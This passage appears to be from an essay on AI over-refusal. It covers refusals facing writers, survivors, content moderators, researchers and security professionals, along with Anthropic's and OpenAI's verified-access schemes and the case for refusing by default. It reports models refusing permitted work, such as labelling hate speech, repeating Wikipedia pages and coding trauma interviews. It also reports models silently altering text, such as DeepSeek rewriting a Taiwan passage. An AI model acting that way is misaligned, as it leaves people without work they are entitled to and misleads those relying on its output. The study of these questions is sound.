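The ban on sexual content involving minors applies to novelists too. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's summary of the February 2025 Model Spec, lists it as the only completely prohibited category. Under the spec, the model may translate or edit erotica and gore that a user supplies, but not sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's constitution also forbids Claude to produce child sexual abuse material under any circumstances. Fictional scenes of this kind can still cause harm, because people can use them for arousal or to groom a child. A novelist can still write about a child's fear, a family's silence or a trial without depicting the abuse sexually, and an assistant should help with that.

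### Survivors and bereaved people

Some people write about dark subjects because they have lived through them. A woman may be writing a memoir of a violent marriage, or a father may be writing a letter to a son who died by suicide. A refusal could be more painful for them than for a novelist, because the model is treating their own lives as unacceptable.

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should generally translate, summarise or correct sensitive text that the user provides, as long as it adds no new forbidden material. OpenAI reasons that users already have the text, so editing it adds very little risk. The woman could therefore get help with the grammar of a chapter about her husband's violence, even if the model wouldn't have written the most graphic passages itself.

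A survivor of childhood sexual abuse is in a harder position, because the exception for editing doesn't cover sexual content involving minors. A plain account of the abuse is very different from material written to arouse, but a filter that flags any paragraph mentioning a child and a sexual act could block both.

When a user writes about suicide in the first person, it can be unclear whether the speaker is the user or a character. The Model Spec tells the model to offer support if the context strongly suggests that the user's life is at risk, even if the user hasn't said so. Suppose the bereaved father writes a poem in his son's voice, and the speaker wants to die. The model can't be certain that the feelings are only the son's, and bereaved people can be at risk themselves. The model could edit the poem and briefly ask how he is coping, which would probably do little harm, given the research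 on asking about suicide. Sending only a crisis number would leave him without help on the poem and might suggest that the model hadn't understood it.

The creative-writing tests didn't include memoirs or poems about real loss, so they don't measure how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from Suhas and colleagues' simulated therapy, in which some models treated a patient's memory of an assault as a current emergency. Researchers could test personal writing by giving models the same passage as a diary entry, a memoir and a chapter of a novel, and comparing the replies.

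## Content moderation, extremism research and journalism

A content moderator pastes a post containing a racial slur into an AI model and asks whether the post breaks the site's rules on hate speech. The person who wrote the post used the slur to insult someone, but the moderator is only mentioning it, just as the sentence "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name without using it to refer to the city. The model could answer that the post is hateful without repeating the slur. If it replies that it can't engage with hateful language, it treats the moderator like the person who wrote the post.

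Moderators, extremism researchers and journalists routinely quote hateful and violent language, but their requests differ in how much of the original text the answer reproduces. A label reproduces none of it, a summary conveys its message, and a translation makes the whole text available to people who couldn't read it before. An analyst may need a recruitment leaflet in English, but a recruiter could hand out the same translation. The case for refusing is therefore weak for labelling and stronger for translation.

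### How refused posts distort a dataset

Platforms and researchers often have a model label thousands of posts so that they can report what share are severe. When the model refuses to label a post, the simplest solution is to drop it. Dropping posts at random would do little harm, but a model is more likely to refuse the worst ones, so the remaining posts are milder on average than the full set.

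Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts, of which 800 are mild and 200 severe. The model refuses 2% of the mild posts (16) and 20% of the severe ones (40), which leaves 784 mild and 160 severe. The measured share of severe posts is 160/944, or 16.9%, when the true share is 20%. In general, if *s* is the true share of severe posts, and the model refuses a proportion *a* of severe posts and *m* of mild ones, the measured share is

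*s*(1 − *a*) / [*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)]

The result is correct only if *a* and *m* are equal, and it changes when the model does. If an updated model refuses only 5% of severe posts, the measured share rises to 19.5%, and the researcher may report that the site has become nastier even though its posts have not changed.

A person then has to label the refused posts, or they stay unlabelled. In this example 40 of the 56 refused posts (71%) are severe, so a human reviewer would get a much more disturbing set of posts than the original. Sparing people that material is one of the main reasons to use a model for moderation.

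### Refusals when labelling and rewriting hate speech

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,178 social media posts that combined text with a picture. The models had to decide whether each post was hateful and, if so, what kind of hate it expressed. GPT-5 refused 261 posts (22.2%), although the prompt described it as an expert safety classifier. The other eight models, including GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each refused at most four.

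GPT-5's refusals followed the pattern in the invented example. It refused 152 of the 462 hateful posts (32.9%) and 109 of the 716 that weren't hateful (15.2%). Sun and colleagues left refused posts out of their scores, which lowers the share of hateful posts among those scored for GPT-5 from 39.2% to 33.8%. Many of the 109 harmless posts it refused contained something that looked hateful in isolation. The dataset includes a caption about "one big, ugly dyke holding everything back", which isn't hateful, presumably because the picture shows a flood barrier.

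The dataset is deliberately difficult, and models wrote many of the captions, so a real moderation queue would probably produce fewer refusals. OpenAI has also released several newer models since GPT-5.

Some researchers count refusals instead of dropping them. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) reports 144 refusals in a test on hateful memes, which the researchers recorded as "hateful" on the assumption that hateful content had triggered the filter. In the invented example, this rule works better than dropping the posts, giving a severe share of 21.6%. It would do worse on GPT-5's results. Even if GPT-5 labelled every other post correctly, counting its refusals as hateful would give a hateful share of 48.5%, while dropping them would give 33.8%, which is closer to the true 39.2%. Either rule can distort the results unless someone checks what the model refused.

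Models also refuse to make hateful text less hateful. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models, most of them now old, to remove the toxicity from English posts while keeping the meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% across models and datasets. The refused posts were generally more toxic than average, and swear words seemed to affect refusals less than a post's overall meaning did.

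Refusals also varied with whom the post was about. Im and colleagues divided each subject's share of refusals by its share of all posts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. If 10% of posts concerned nationality, about 16% of refusals would. A website that used such a model to tone down comments would therefore fail more often when the target was a national or religious group. The posts about nationality may have been more toxic, though, and the ratios don't show whether the subject or the toxicity led to the refusals.

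These rates include answers that did the task but added a moral lecture, and another model decided which answers counted. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes a check on 218,901 answers that an AI judge had marked as refusals, which found that 36.5% probably weren't. The judge typically missed answers surrounded by a lot of hedging. That test used different questions, so its error rate doesn't carry over to hate speech, but the result is a good reason to have people read a sample of the answers.

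Refusals are much rarer when the text is merely opinionated. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve tweets on contested subjects such as abortion and feminism, and to turn one-sentence arguments into posts. These are the percentages that the models refused:

| Model | Improving a tweet | Turning an argument into a post |
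|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.89 | 1.11 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.85 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues attribute the refusals to offensive language in some of the original texts, and removed the refusals before the analysis. Leaving out 0.45% of answers can change a measured share by less than half a percentage point, but leaving out 8.89% could matter. For most of these models, the edits were a bigger problem than the refusals. The models shifted the opinions in the texts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism, even though the researchers had told them to preserve the meaning.

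### AI Watchman

A request to repeat text the user has just supplied is almost a pure case of mention, because the answer gives the user nothing new. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, used such requests to build AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals over time. They chose 421 topics, mostly from the list used by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored in China. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and sent each to the models after the words "repeat after me:". The system repeats the test every two weeks and publishes the results on a website.

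They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that labels text as violent, sexual, hateful and so on. The table gives the percentage of pages that each system refused or flagged in the summer of 2025.

| System | All pages | Topics censored in China | Category refused or flagged most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | US political figures |
| GPT-5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Politics and government |
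| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5 | 31.4 | Topics censored in China |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7 | 30.5 | Topics censored in China |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4 | 5.2 | Topics censored in China |

GPT-5's lower refusal rate is less of an improvement than it seems. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Excluding those refusals, both models refused between 1.1% and 1.2% of pages. But length may not be the real reason for those refusals. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs, saying it was long, detailed and sensitive, yet it reproduced longer pages more than 380 times over several rounds of testing.

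The figures also leave out answers that neither complied nor openly refused. GPT-5 sometimes cut or summarised the text, and DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. Researchers may not notice these changes, as they would an open refusal.

GPT-5 sometimes explained its refusals in ways that confused quoting a claim with making it. It wouldn't repeat Wikipedia's page on ethnic stereotypes because the page contained derogatory stereotypes. It also refused to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, because the allegations could be defamatory. A journalist who asked it to check quotations in an article on either subject might also be refused.

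Refusals also changed without announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, which is probably two pages to six, since each topic had about ten pages. In early September GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, and GPT-4.1's abortion refusals rose shortly afterwards. To check that this wasn't chance, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the page on the history of abortion another 100 times, and it refused every time. It never refused a page about skilled workers. They note that Texas was passing a law on abortion pills that week, but they have no evidence that it caused the change.

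Such monitoring is expensive for outsiders. Dai and colleagues estimate that testing DeepSeek and the two GPT models weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees. Repeating each request enough times to measure chance variation could multiply that cost by a hundred.

### Testimony, leaked files and abuse reports

The best-documented case of refusals disrupting this kind of work comes from research on gun violence. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models to list the themes in each excerpt from interviews with 21 Black men who had survived violent injuries in the Washington area. The researchers usually told the models to act as an anthropologist studying gun violence survivors. Across 118 versions of the experiment, the models refused an average of 44% of requests.

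The stated reason for refusing was most often that the men's accounts of violence were too graphic, and sometimes that the model couldn't discuss content that glorifies violence. One racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, although the men weren't using it as an insult. The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, which the study had set out to examine. The refusals removed up to 65% of some men's accounts.

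How much refusals harm the research depends on what the researcher wants to know. Human coders had identified 11 main themes, and the best versions of the experiment found all 11 despite the refusals. A model can refuse many excerpts and still find a theme that comes up repeatedly. If it refused 44% of excerpts at random, it would have less than a 2% chance of missing a theme that appeared in five excerpts, but a 44% chance of missing one that appeared only once. Finding all 11 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the best versions suggested about 3,000 and 7,000 themes, most of which matched nothing the human coders had found.

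Human-rights investigators work with similar testimony, in which the most important event may appear in a single sentence. Child-protection staff could also find that a child's account of abuse triggers the same filters as a survivor's memoir. Nobody seems to have published refusal rates for atrocity evidence or abuse reports, so the survivors' interviews are the closest comparison. The models in that study were small and from 2024, so larger, newer ones may do better.

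Journalists' experience is mostly known through complaints and general tests. In *Silenced by Design*, a post on an effective altruism forum, a user describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a +972 Magazine article about the role of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot refused, citing "blocked content", and then refused to summarise a think tank's report. The complaint is specific and concerns public documents, but it comes from one person and doesn't establish what triggered the block. For Gizmodo's *We Tested AI Censorship*, journalists put 20 prompts to five chatbots in 2024, and Gemini refused half. They chose the prompts to be controversial, so the result is weak evidence of how often a reporter's ordinary work is blocked.

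The closest large test of background research, by Noels and colleagues, found that models refused 3.3% of 156,486 requests for information about 2,371 political figures. They also looked for omissions, defined as leaving out a crime, harm or achievement that most of the other models mentioned. Models tended either to refuse or to omit, and seldom did both. Some were much more restrictive about figures from their developer's own country, which would be a particular problem for reporters there who cover domestic politics. But some omissions may have occurred because the model lacked the information, and all the models date from 2024.

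A clearer case of blocked evidence comes from computer security, where Hugging Face had to switch models to analyse its own attack logs.

### When the answer can do the same harm as the original

A summary of propaganda can spread it, especially if the reader doesn't know where it came from. The Insider, an investigative news site, reports on a test by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders in which chatbots summarised articles from media outlets under EU sanctions. The chatbots gave links and long excerpts without consistently mentioning the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's chatbot resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. Refusing protects casual readers but would also deny summaries to a journalist investigating the outlets. A chatbot that always named the outlet and said it was under sanctions would help both, though it might not satisfy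 the sanctions rules.

Translating extremist material can directly help recruiters. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a man convicted in the United States of supporting al-Qaeda, partly for translating extremist books and videos into English. It also cites a professional code that requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public interest.

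Their experiment combined 1,357 harmful texts, written by a model with few restrictions, with nine ordinary tasks such as translating, summarising and polishing. An automated filter classified as harmful 35.5% of GPT-5.2's answers and 38.9% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Averaged over nine models, the rate was 51.2% for translation but only 7.1% for writing new posts on the same theme about an invented ethnic group. The models may therefore already pass on hateful text more readily than they produce it, though part of the gap arises because an accurate translation of a hateful text is also hateful.

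Chu and colleagues count those translations as failures, but a war-crimes investigator would consider them successes. The prompts didn't include the user's reason for wanting the text, so the results can't show whether a model would treat a recruiter and an investigator differently. Llama 3 looked safest, with 4.3% of its answers judged harmful. Its close successor, Llama 3.1, was one of the models that refused so many of the gun violence interviews. The same caution can therefore be judged good behaviour in one study and a serious fault in the other.

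A safe completion is enough for some of these users. A moderator who can't read a post in Somali may only need to know that it calls for violence against a neighbouring clan, and a model can explain that without producing a polished translation. But a prosecutor needs the exact words, because whether a speech was incitement can depend on a single verb.

Leaked files raise a different concern because they contain people's names. A journalist who has the membership list of a violent group might ask a model to match the names with employers and home towns. The same request could help a vigilante, or a government looking for dissidents, and the list may include informants or people who left years ago. Answering would also give the user information they didn't have. Refusing to build profiles of private individuals is therefore easier to justify than refusing to summarise the group's leaflets,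 and the model could still help the journalist check whether the list is genuine.

Labelling carries the least risk. Someone could reword a hateful post until a model no longer labelled it hateful, then publish that version. But they could do much the same by posting on the site and seeing what its moderators removed, so refusing moderators' requests would be a poor way to prevent it.

### Specialised and locally run models

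A classifier that only labels text doesn't refuse requests, but it can still mistake a description of harm for harmful content. In AI Watchman, 81.5% of the Wikipedia text that OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged was flagged for violence, including an account of human-rights violations in Turkmenistan and a description of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. An archive that automatically deleted whatever the endpoint flagged would lose evidence. When Chu and colleagues compared filters with human judgements, the better ones were right only about 80% of the time.

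Extremists also use coded language that general tools miss. *IYKYK* (2025) reports that further training on text from extremist platforms made models better at detecting radical and toxic content. Its team shares these models and the data only with verified researchers who sign a responsible-use agreement. This keeps the material away from recruiters but may also exclude freelance reporters.

Other researchers run general models on their own computers, which also keeps confidential interviews and leaked files away from an outside company. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) describes a search for extremist writing in 200,000 documents from a public collection of AI training data. The researchers used open models that needed one or two data-centre graphics cards, had GPT-4o mini recheck the results, and then gave 30 of the remaining texts to a specialist. She classed ten as extremist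 and six as hate speech. Four were news articles about extremism or terrorism and one argued against extremism, so two rounds of automated checking had still mistaken some texts about extremism for extremist texts. This approach therefore requires an expert's time as well as the hardware.

Running a model locally removes the provider's filters but not the refusals the model learned in training. Zhu and colleagues ran both Llama models on university machines and still had nearly half their requests refused. The smaller model needed about 6 GB of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have, while the larger needed 34 GB. It is worth testing a model on a sample of the worst material before buying hardware for it.

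A cheaper remedy is to record every refused item and have a second model label it. The other models that Sun and colleagues tested would probably have labelled nearly all of the 261 posts that GPT-5 refused. But if the second model is stricter or more lenient than the first, it will apply a different standard to the most extreme posts than the first model applied to the rest. Both models should therefore label some of the same posts to show how much their labels differ.

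## Stated and verified professional credentials

Many professionals could avoid mistaken refusals if the AI model had information about who they were. The simplest way to provide it is an authorisation claim, a statement such as "I'm an intensive-care nurse" or "the owner has hired me to test this server" that the model can't check. Someone planning a crime could type the same words just as easily. Some providers therefore offer verified access, in which they check who a user is and then apply fewer restrictions.

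### How much a claim is worth as evidence

Suppose honest users make an authorisation claim in 30% of their sensitive requests, and impostors make one in 60% of theirs because they expect the model to doubt them. A claim should then make the model more suspicious:

odds of bad intent after the claim = odds before × (0.60 / 0.30)

The odds double, but the effect depends on how common impostors are to begin with.

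| Ill-meant requests overall | Ill-meant among requests with a claim | Ill-meant among requests without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 6% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.06% |

Even in the first row, more than four in five people who make a claim are honest. On these numbers, the higher refusal rates that Campbell and colleagues found after authorisation claims would be hard to justify unless impostors were already common or the possible harm was very large.

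The 30% and 60% are invented, and the real figures would change if models started giving more help to users who claim credentials. Typing a claim is easy, so impostors would soon do it every time and honest users would learn to do the same, and the claim would no longer help distinguish between them.

Giving fuller answers to people who claim credentials also favours those willing to lie. For example, if Gringras's patient had pretended to be a psychiatrist, Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have provided the taper schedule it withheld.

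A claim can still help the model choose a suitable answer. A nurse probably wants a dose per kilogram, while a parent wants to know whether to call a poison line. The model can accept a claim that would do little harm if it were false. Supporting detail is better evidence than a job title alone. For example, pasting in thousands of lines from a company's server logs supports a user's claim to be an incident responder, though an intruder could have copied the logs.

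A verified credential is stronger evidence than a claim because impostors find it harder to get. Suppose 10% of requests are malicious, and half of honest users but only 1% of impostors can pass a provider's checks. The share of malicious requests falls to about 0.2% among verified users and rises to 18% among everyone else, the same as after an authorisation claim in the first example. Verification would justify relaxing the rules for verified users, but tightening them for everyone else would mostly restrict honest people who couldn't get verified.

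### What users, businesses and providers can establish

Users can explain a purpose that the provider has no other way of knowing, such as a novelist's plot or a daughter's reason for asking about her father's blood test, but their statements don't prove that the purpose is real.

A business that builds an app on a language model can add instructions that the model reads before each conversation. A hospital might write that all users are clinicians who have signed in with staff accounts. If this is true, it is much better evidence than a user's own statement that they are a nurse, because the hospital has checked its employees' qualifications and can find out who asked a question. But anyone with a developer account can write the same instruction, so its value depends on what the model's provider knows about the business. The hospital also can't guarantee that every question concerns a patient,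 or that nobody else is using a clinician's unlocked computer.

Verification can establish a person's name, their employer and sometimes the kind of work the employer does, but not what the person will do with a particular answer. A qualified penetration tester may still attack a system without the owner's permission, though verification makes this riskier for the tester because the provider knows whom to ban or report.

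### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a scheme that had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three. The scheme applies to recent versions of Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet and requires a paid plan. In the table below, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
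|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, assessing and validating flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |

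Individuals have to show a physical passport, driving licence or similar photo document, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant tests systems professionally. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

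Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service so nobody can use it), mass destruction of data, and anything the user openly describes as malicious. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology filters.

An approved company also can't pass its access on to customers. With a separate approval, its staff can use Claude on a client's behalf and hand over the finished work, but the company can't yet get approval for a product that lets customers write their own prompts. So in this field, Anthropic doesn't accept a business's assurance about who its users are.

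### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue level for work such as malware analysis and incident response, and a Red level for advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18.

They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. OpenAI made this a condition for existing individual users from 1 October 2026. The rule is sensible because a verified account is worth stealing, but it adds another expense. Biometric Update reports that the identity check, run by the company Persona, includes a government ID and signals such as the condition of the user's device.

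As of late November 2026, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users get the same safeguards as the general public, and only Red reduces refusals. An independent researcher who passes every check may therefore see no reduction in refusals on those two models.

Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI at first limited it to a few customers because of concerns that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

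Neither level allows users to test systems without permission or to offer the access to their own customers. Some safeguards remain even at the Red level.

### Verified users who still met refusals

In July 2026, security professionals complained that verification hadn't made the models predictable. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, written for the Russian site SecurityLab, that a verified user could send the same request on different days and get a detailed answer, a shortened safe version or a complete refusal. Specialists then spent their time finding acceptable wording instead of analysing code.

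Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said that a researcher can hardly confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Antipov attributes Anley's comments to a TechCrunch article of 23 July 2026 on how guardrails hamper offensive security research.

A suspected flaw may be harmless because an attacker can't reach the faulty code or because the flaw appears only in a rare configuration. A controlled attack can show whether the flaw is harmful and how urgently the owner needs to fix it. Repeating the attack after the fix shows whether the fix works. A model that helps find suspected flaws but won't help reproduce them can leave a team with a long list and no good way to decide what to repair first.

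Anthropic's current levels only partly solve this problem. Defense Access covers validating a flaw, which sometimes requires an exploit, but only Red Team Access covers writing one. Individual bug bounty hunters can apply only for Defense Access, so they may still be unable to do some of the work needed to confirm a flaw.

The July complaints came from a handful of people, and Antipov gives no refusal rates. Some researchers said the filters barely affected them because they used AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code. But an employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stopped as soon as it recognised a security task. The company hadn't joined a verified access scheme, so this account is evidence only about the standard safeguards.

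The providers' own documents support the central complaint. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still meet refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work. OpenAI lists several causes, including overly ambiguous requests and the use of a standard model. Daybreak's reduced refusals are also off by default, so an approved user who forgets to turn them on gets the ordinary safeguards. Nobody has published a comparison of refusal rates before and after verification, which would show how much the schemes help.

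### Schemes for life scientists and clinicians

For biology, OpenAI verifies organisations rather than individuals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to give a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, genomics, laboratory support and scientific teaching under an institution's supervision.

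The organisation also takes on legal duties to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover certain costs to OpenAI if someone uses the access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim. The form asks about background checks, ways to report misconduct, and a named person who monitors insider threats, all of which a large university may already have.

OpenAI has a stricter process for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life-science research. OpenAI's *Request access* limits the preview to eligible institutions. *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI's account of an older scheme, explains such exceptions by acknowledging that the standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

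Anthropic's scheme for vetted life scientists matters most in the fields its biology filter still covers, such as virology and toxicology. But scientists who prove their credentials don't always get fewer refusals. In August, Anthropic offered a team plan to heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, who could then add their researchers. The plan made Claude more affordable, but biologists and chemists still faced restrictions at the time.

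The approved uses of OpenAI's biology scheme include clinical and public-health work, so clinicians can benefit if an employer such as a hospital applies. A doctor with a personal account could not apply. This restriction hardly matters for most clinical questions, because models rarely refuse them. It matters more for the few that require a dangerous number, such as a lethal dose. A tool that checks professional registration would be more useful for those questions than a scheme designed for laboratories.

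### Who can't get verified

Many biologists pay for their own accounts. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from August and September 2026, a virologist in Taiwan wrote that their university has no institutional account through which to apply. ChatGPT had blocked the virologist's question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during enterovirus infection. The virologist blamed the words "virus" and "replication", but a filter covering virology as a subject would also have blocked the question.

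Another researcher in the thread had already written a manuscript and couldn't get it checked for spelling mistakes. An immunology student in the United States, whose department paid for a personal account, reported losing help with half of their work. The student proposed verifying individuals every year using background checks, transcripts and publications. This would help many doctoral students, but probably not a beginner who has published nothing.

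These are unverified posts from annoyed customers, so they don't show how common the problem is. But they are right that OpenAI's biology form accepts only organisations. A scientist's access therefore depends partly on whether their university has the money and staff to apply. One poster pointed out that this further disadvantages researchers in countries such as Brazil, who already have less access to computers and laboratory supplies.

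Students of computer security face similar limits. A 17-year-old in a cyber defence club is too young for Daybreak, and an adult student applying alone can get only the Blue level. A university could apply for its students, but they would have to wait for it to do so.

Small clinics can apply as organisations, but a practice with two doctors and a receptionist is unlikely to have a named person monitoring insider threats. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and can't approve people outside those where it's available, however good their credentials are.

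Some eligible people fail anyway. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another forum thread, an applicant describes passing the identity check and then being told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff couldn't explain the result or pass the case on. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. OpenAI confirms that support staff can't overturn a denial or give details of the checks. This secrecy may stop impostors from learning how to pass, but it also prevents honest applicants from correcting a mistake. After fixing a fault in its verification process, OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access, apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

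Patients have no professional credential to show. A person running out of Xanax needs safe advice because of their situation, which no professional register can confirm. They could prove it only with medical records, which are more sensitive than a passport. Verified access could let an AI provider give doctors more detail, but it doesn't help patients whose questions the model wrongly refuses.

### The providers' reply and the cost to privacy

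Both companies argue that selective access is better than giving dangerous tools to everyone or to nobody. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a limited "defender's window" in which to get advanced AI to defenders before strong offensive capabilities spread. OpenAI also invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and maintainers of open-source software to seek subsidised use through its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. This could lower the cost for some groups that the schemes might otherwise exclude, though applying doesn't guarantee money or access.

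Anthropic adds that people don't need verification for everyday work such as reviewing code and patching known problems. That should cover most programmers, but it didn't help the engineer behind techtipsy when a safeguard stopped a one-line fix.

The same engineer objected that getting an exemption meant handing over an identity document, waiting several business days and giving up any exemption from data retention. Anthropic's official terms are somewhat milder. The company aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Everyone else has to let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse.

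Storage is a serious concern in security research because a flaw that nobody else knows about can be worth millions of dollars, and criminals could use a leaked flaw before a fix exists. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company Crowdfense, said his colleagues use commercial models mainly to understand how existing software works. According to Antipov, they prefer to run models on their own computers when looking for flaws and writing exploits. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models, which require no identity check.

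Stolen verification records could reveal which systems named researchers are testing. Providers could reduce this risk by deleting identity documents after making a decision and keeping only a record of the result. Monitoring verified users is harder to give up, because an identity check can't show what they do later.

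## Whether refusing is the safe default

Verification can establish who some users are, but most people who ask a sensitive question have no credential to check. A common view is that a system in doubt should refuse, since nobody can misuse an answer they never received. The argument has four premises:

1. A refused person loses little, because the information is available elsewhere.
2. Harm done by an answer is worse than harm done by silence.
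3. Some answers do so much harm that preventing them outweighs many small losses.
4. If a refusal is a mistake, someone will notice and correct it.

Strong premises can sometimes make up for a weak one. If an answer could help someone kill thousands of people, refusing may be right even when honest users lose a lot. If the worst outcome is mild, the case for refusing depends much more on honest users losing almost nothing.

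### Finding the answer somewhere else

Suppose a parent and a poisoner can each look up the toxic dose of paracetamol in a minute. A refusal delays each of them by a minute, so it does the parent almost no harm but also does almost nothing to prevent a poisoning.

A short calculation shows when availability matters. Let *b* be the share of people asking who mean harm, *H* the harm one of them does with the answer, and *L* the loss to an honest person who goes without it. Honest people have a chance *e* of finding the answer elsewhere in time, and wrongdoers have a chance *w*. Refusing everyone prevents more harm than it causes if

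*b*(1 − *w*)*H* > (1 − *b*)(1 − *e*)*L*

If *e* and *w* are equal, these terms cancel, so availability lowers the stakes without favouring either choice. It affects the decision only when one group can find the answer more easily than the other. In these invented examples, one person in 1,000 means harm:

| People asking | Honest people who find it elsewhere in time | Wrongdoers who do | *H* must exceed *L* by a factor of about |
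|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups search equally well | 90% | 90% | 1,000 |
| A parent with an open bottle, a poisoner with weeks to plan | 50% | 99% | 50,000 |
| A virologist with colleagues, an attacker working alone | 95% | 50% | 100 |

A wrongdoer with time to spare can wait, search elsewhere and invent a new pretext, but honest users are often short of time, as Hugging Face's team was after the break-in. Someone who reads only Zulu probably has fewer other places to look. A teenager who shares a computer with her parents, or a woman asking about abortion where it is illegal, may not be able to look elsewhere privately.

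The virologist's case favours refusal because a working scientist can ask a colleague how to fix a failed experiment, while someone secretly making a weapon can't. There is also reason to refuse requests for suicide methods. The person asking is the one in danger, and suicidal crises often pass, so even an hour's delay may save a life.

Access to professionals also changes over time. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, warns in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* that rising costs and hospital and clinic closures could lead more patients to use chatbots instead of seeking professional advice. Those patients would lose more from a refusal than people who can call a doctor. They would also find it harder to check a wrong answer, which is ECRI's concern.

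### When silence is itself a wrong

Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and the law often reflects this view. In most American states, a passer-by has no general duty to rescue a stranger. If an AI provider is like the passer-by, it does nothing wrong by refusing to answer.

Professionals often don't have the option of saying nothing. A doctor has to tell patients about the serious risks of a treatment and can be liable for not telling them about an abnormal test result. A pharmacist may refuse to fill a prescription that looks forged, but one who notices a dangerous interaction between two medicines and hands them over without saying anything has failed at the job. Librarians aren't responsible for their readers' health, but the American Library Association's code of ethics commits them to resisting censorship and protecting readers' privacy. Hiding a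 toxicology textbook from anyone who looked suspicious would go against that commitment.

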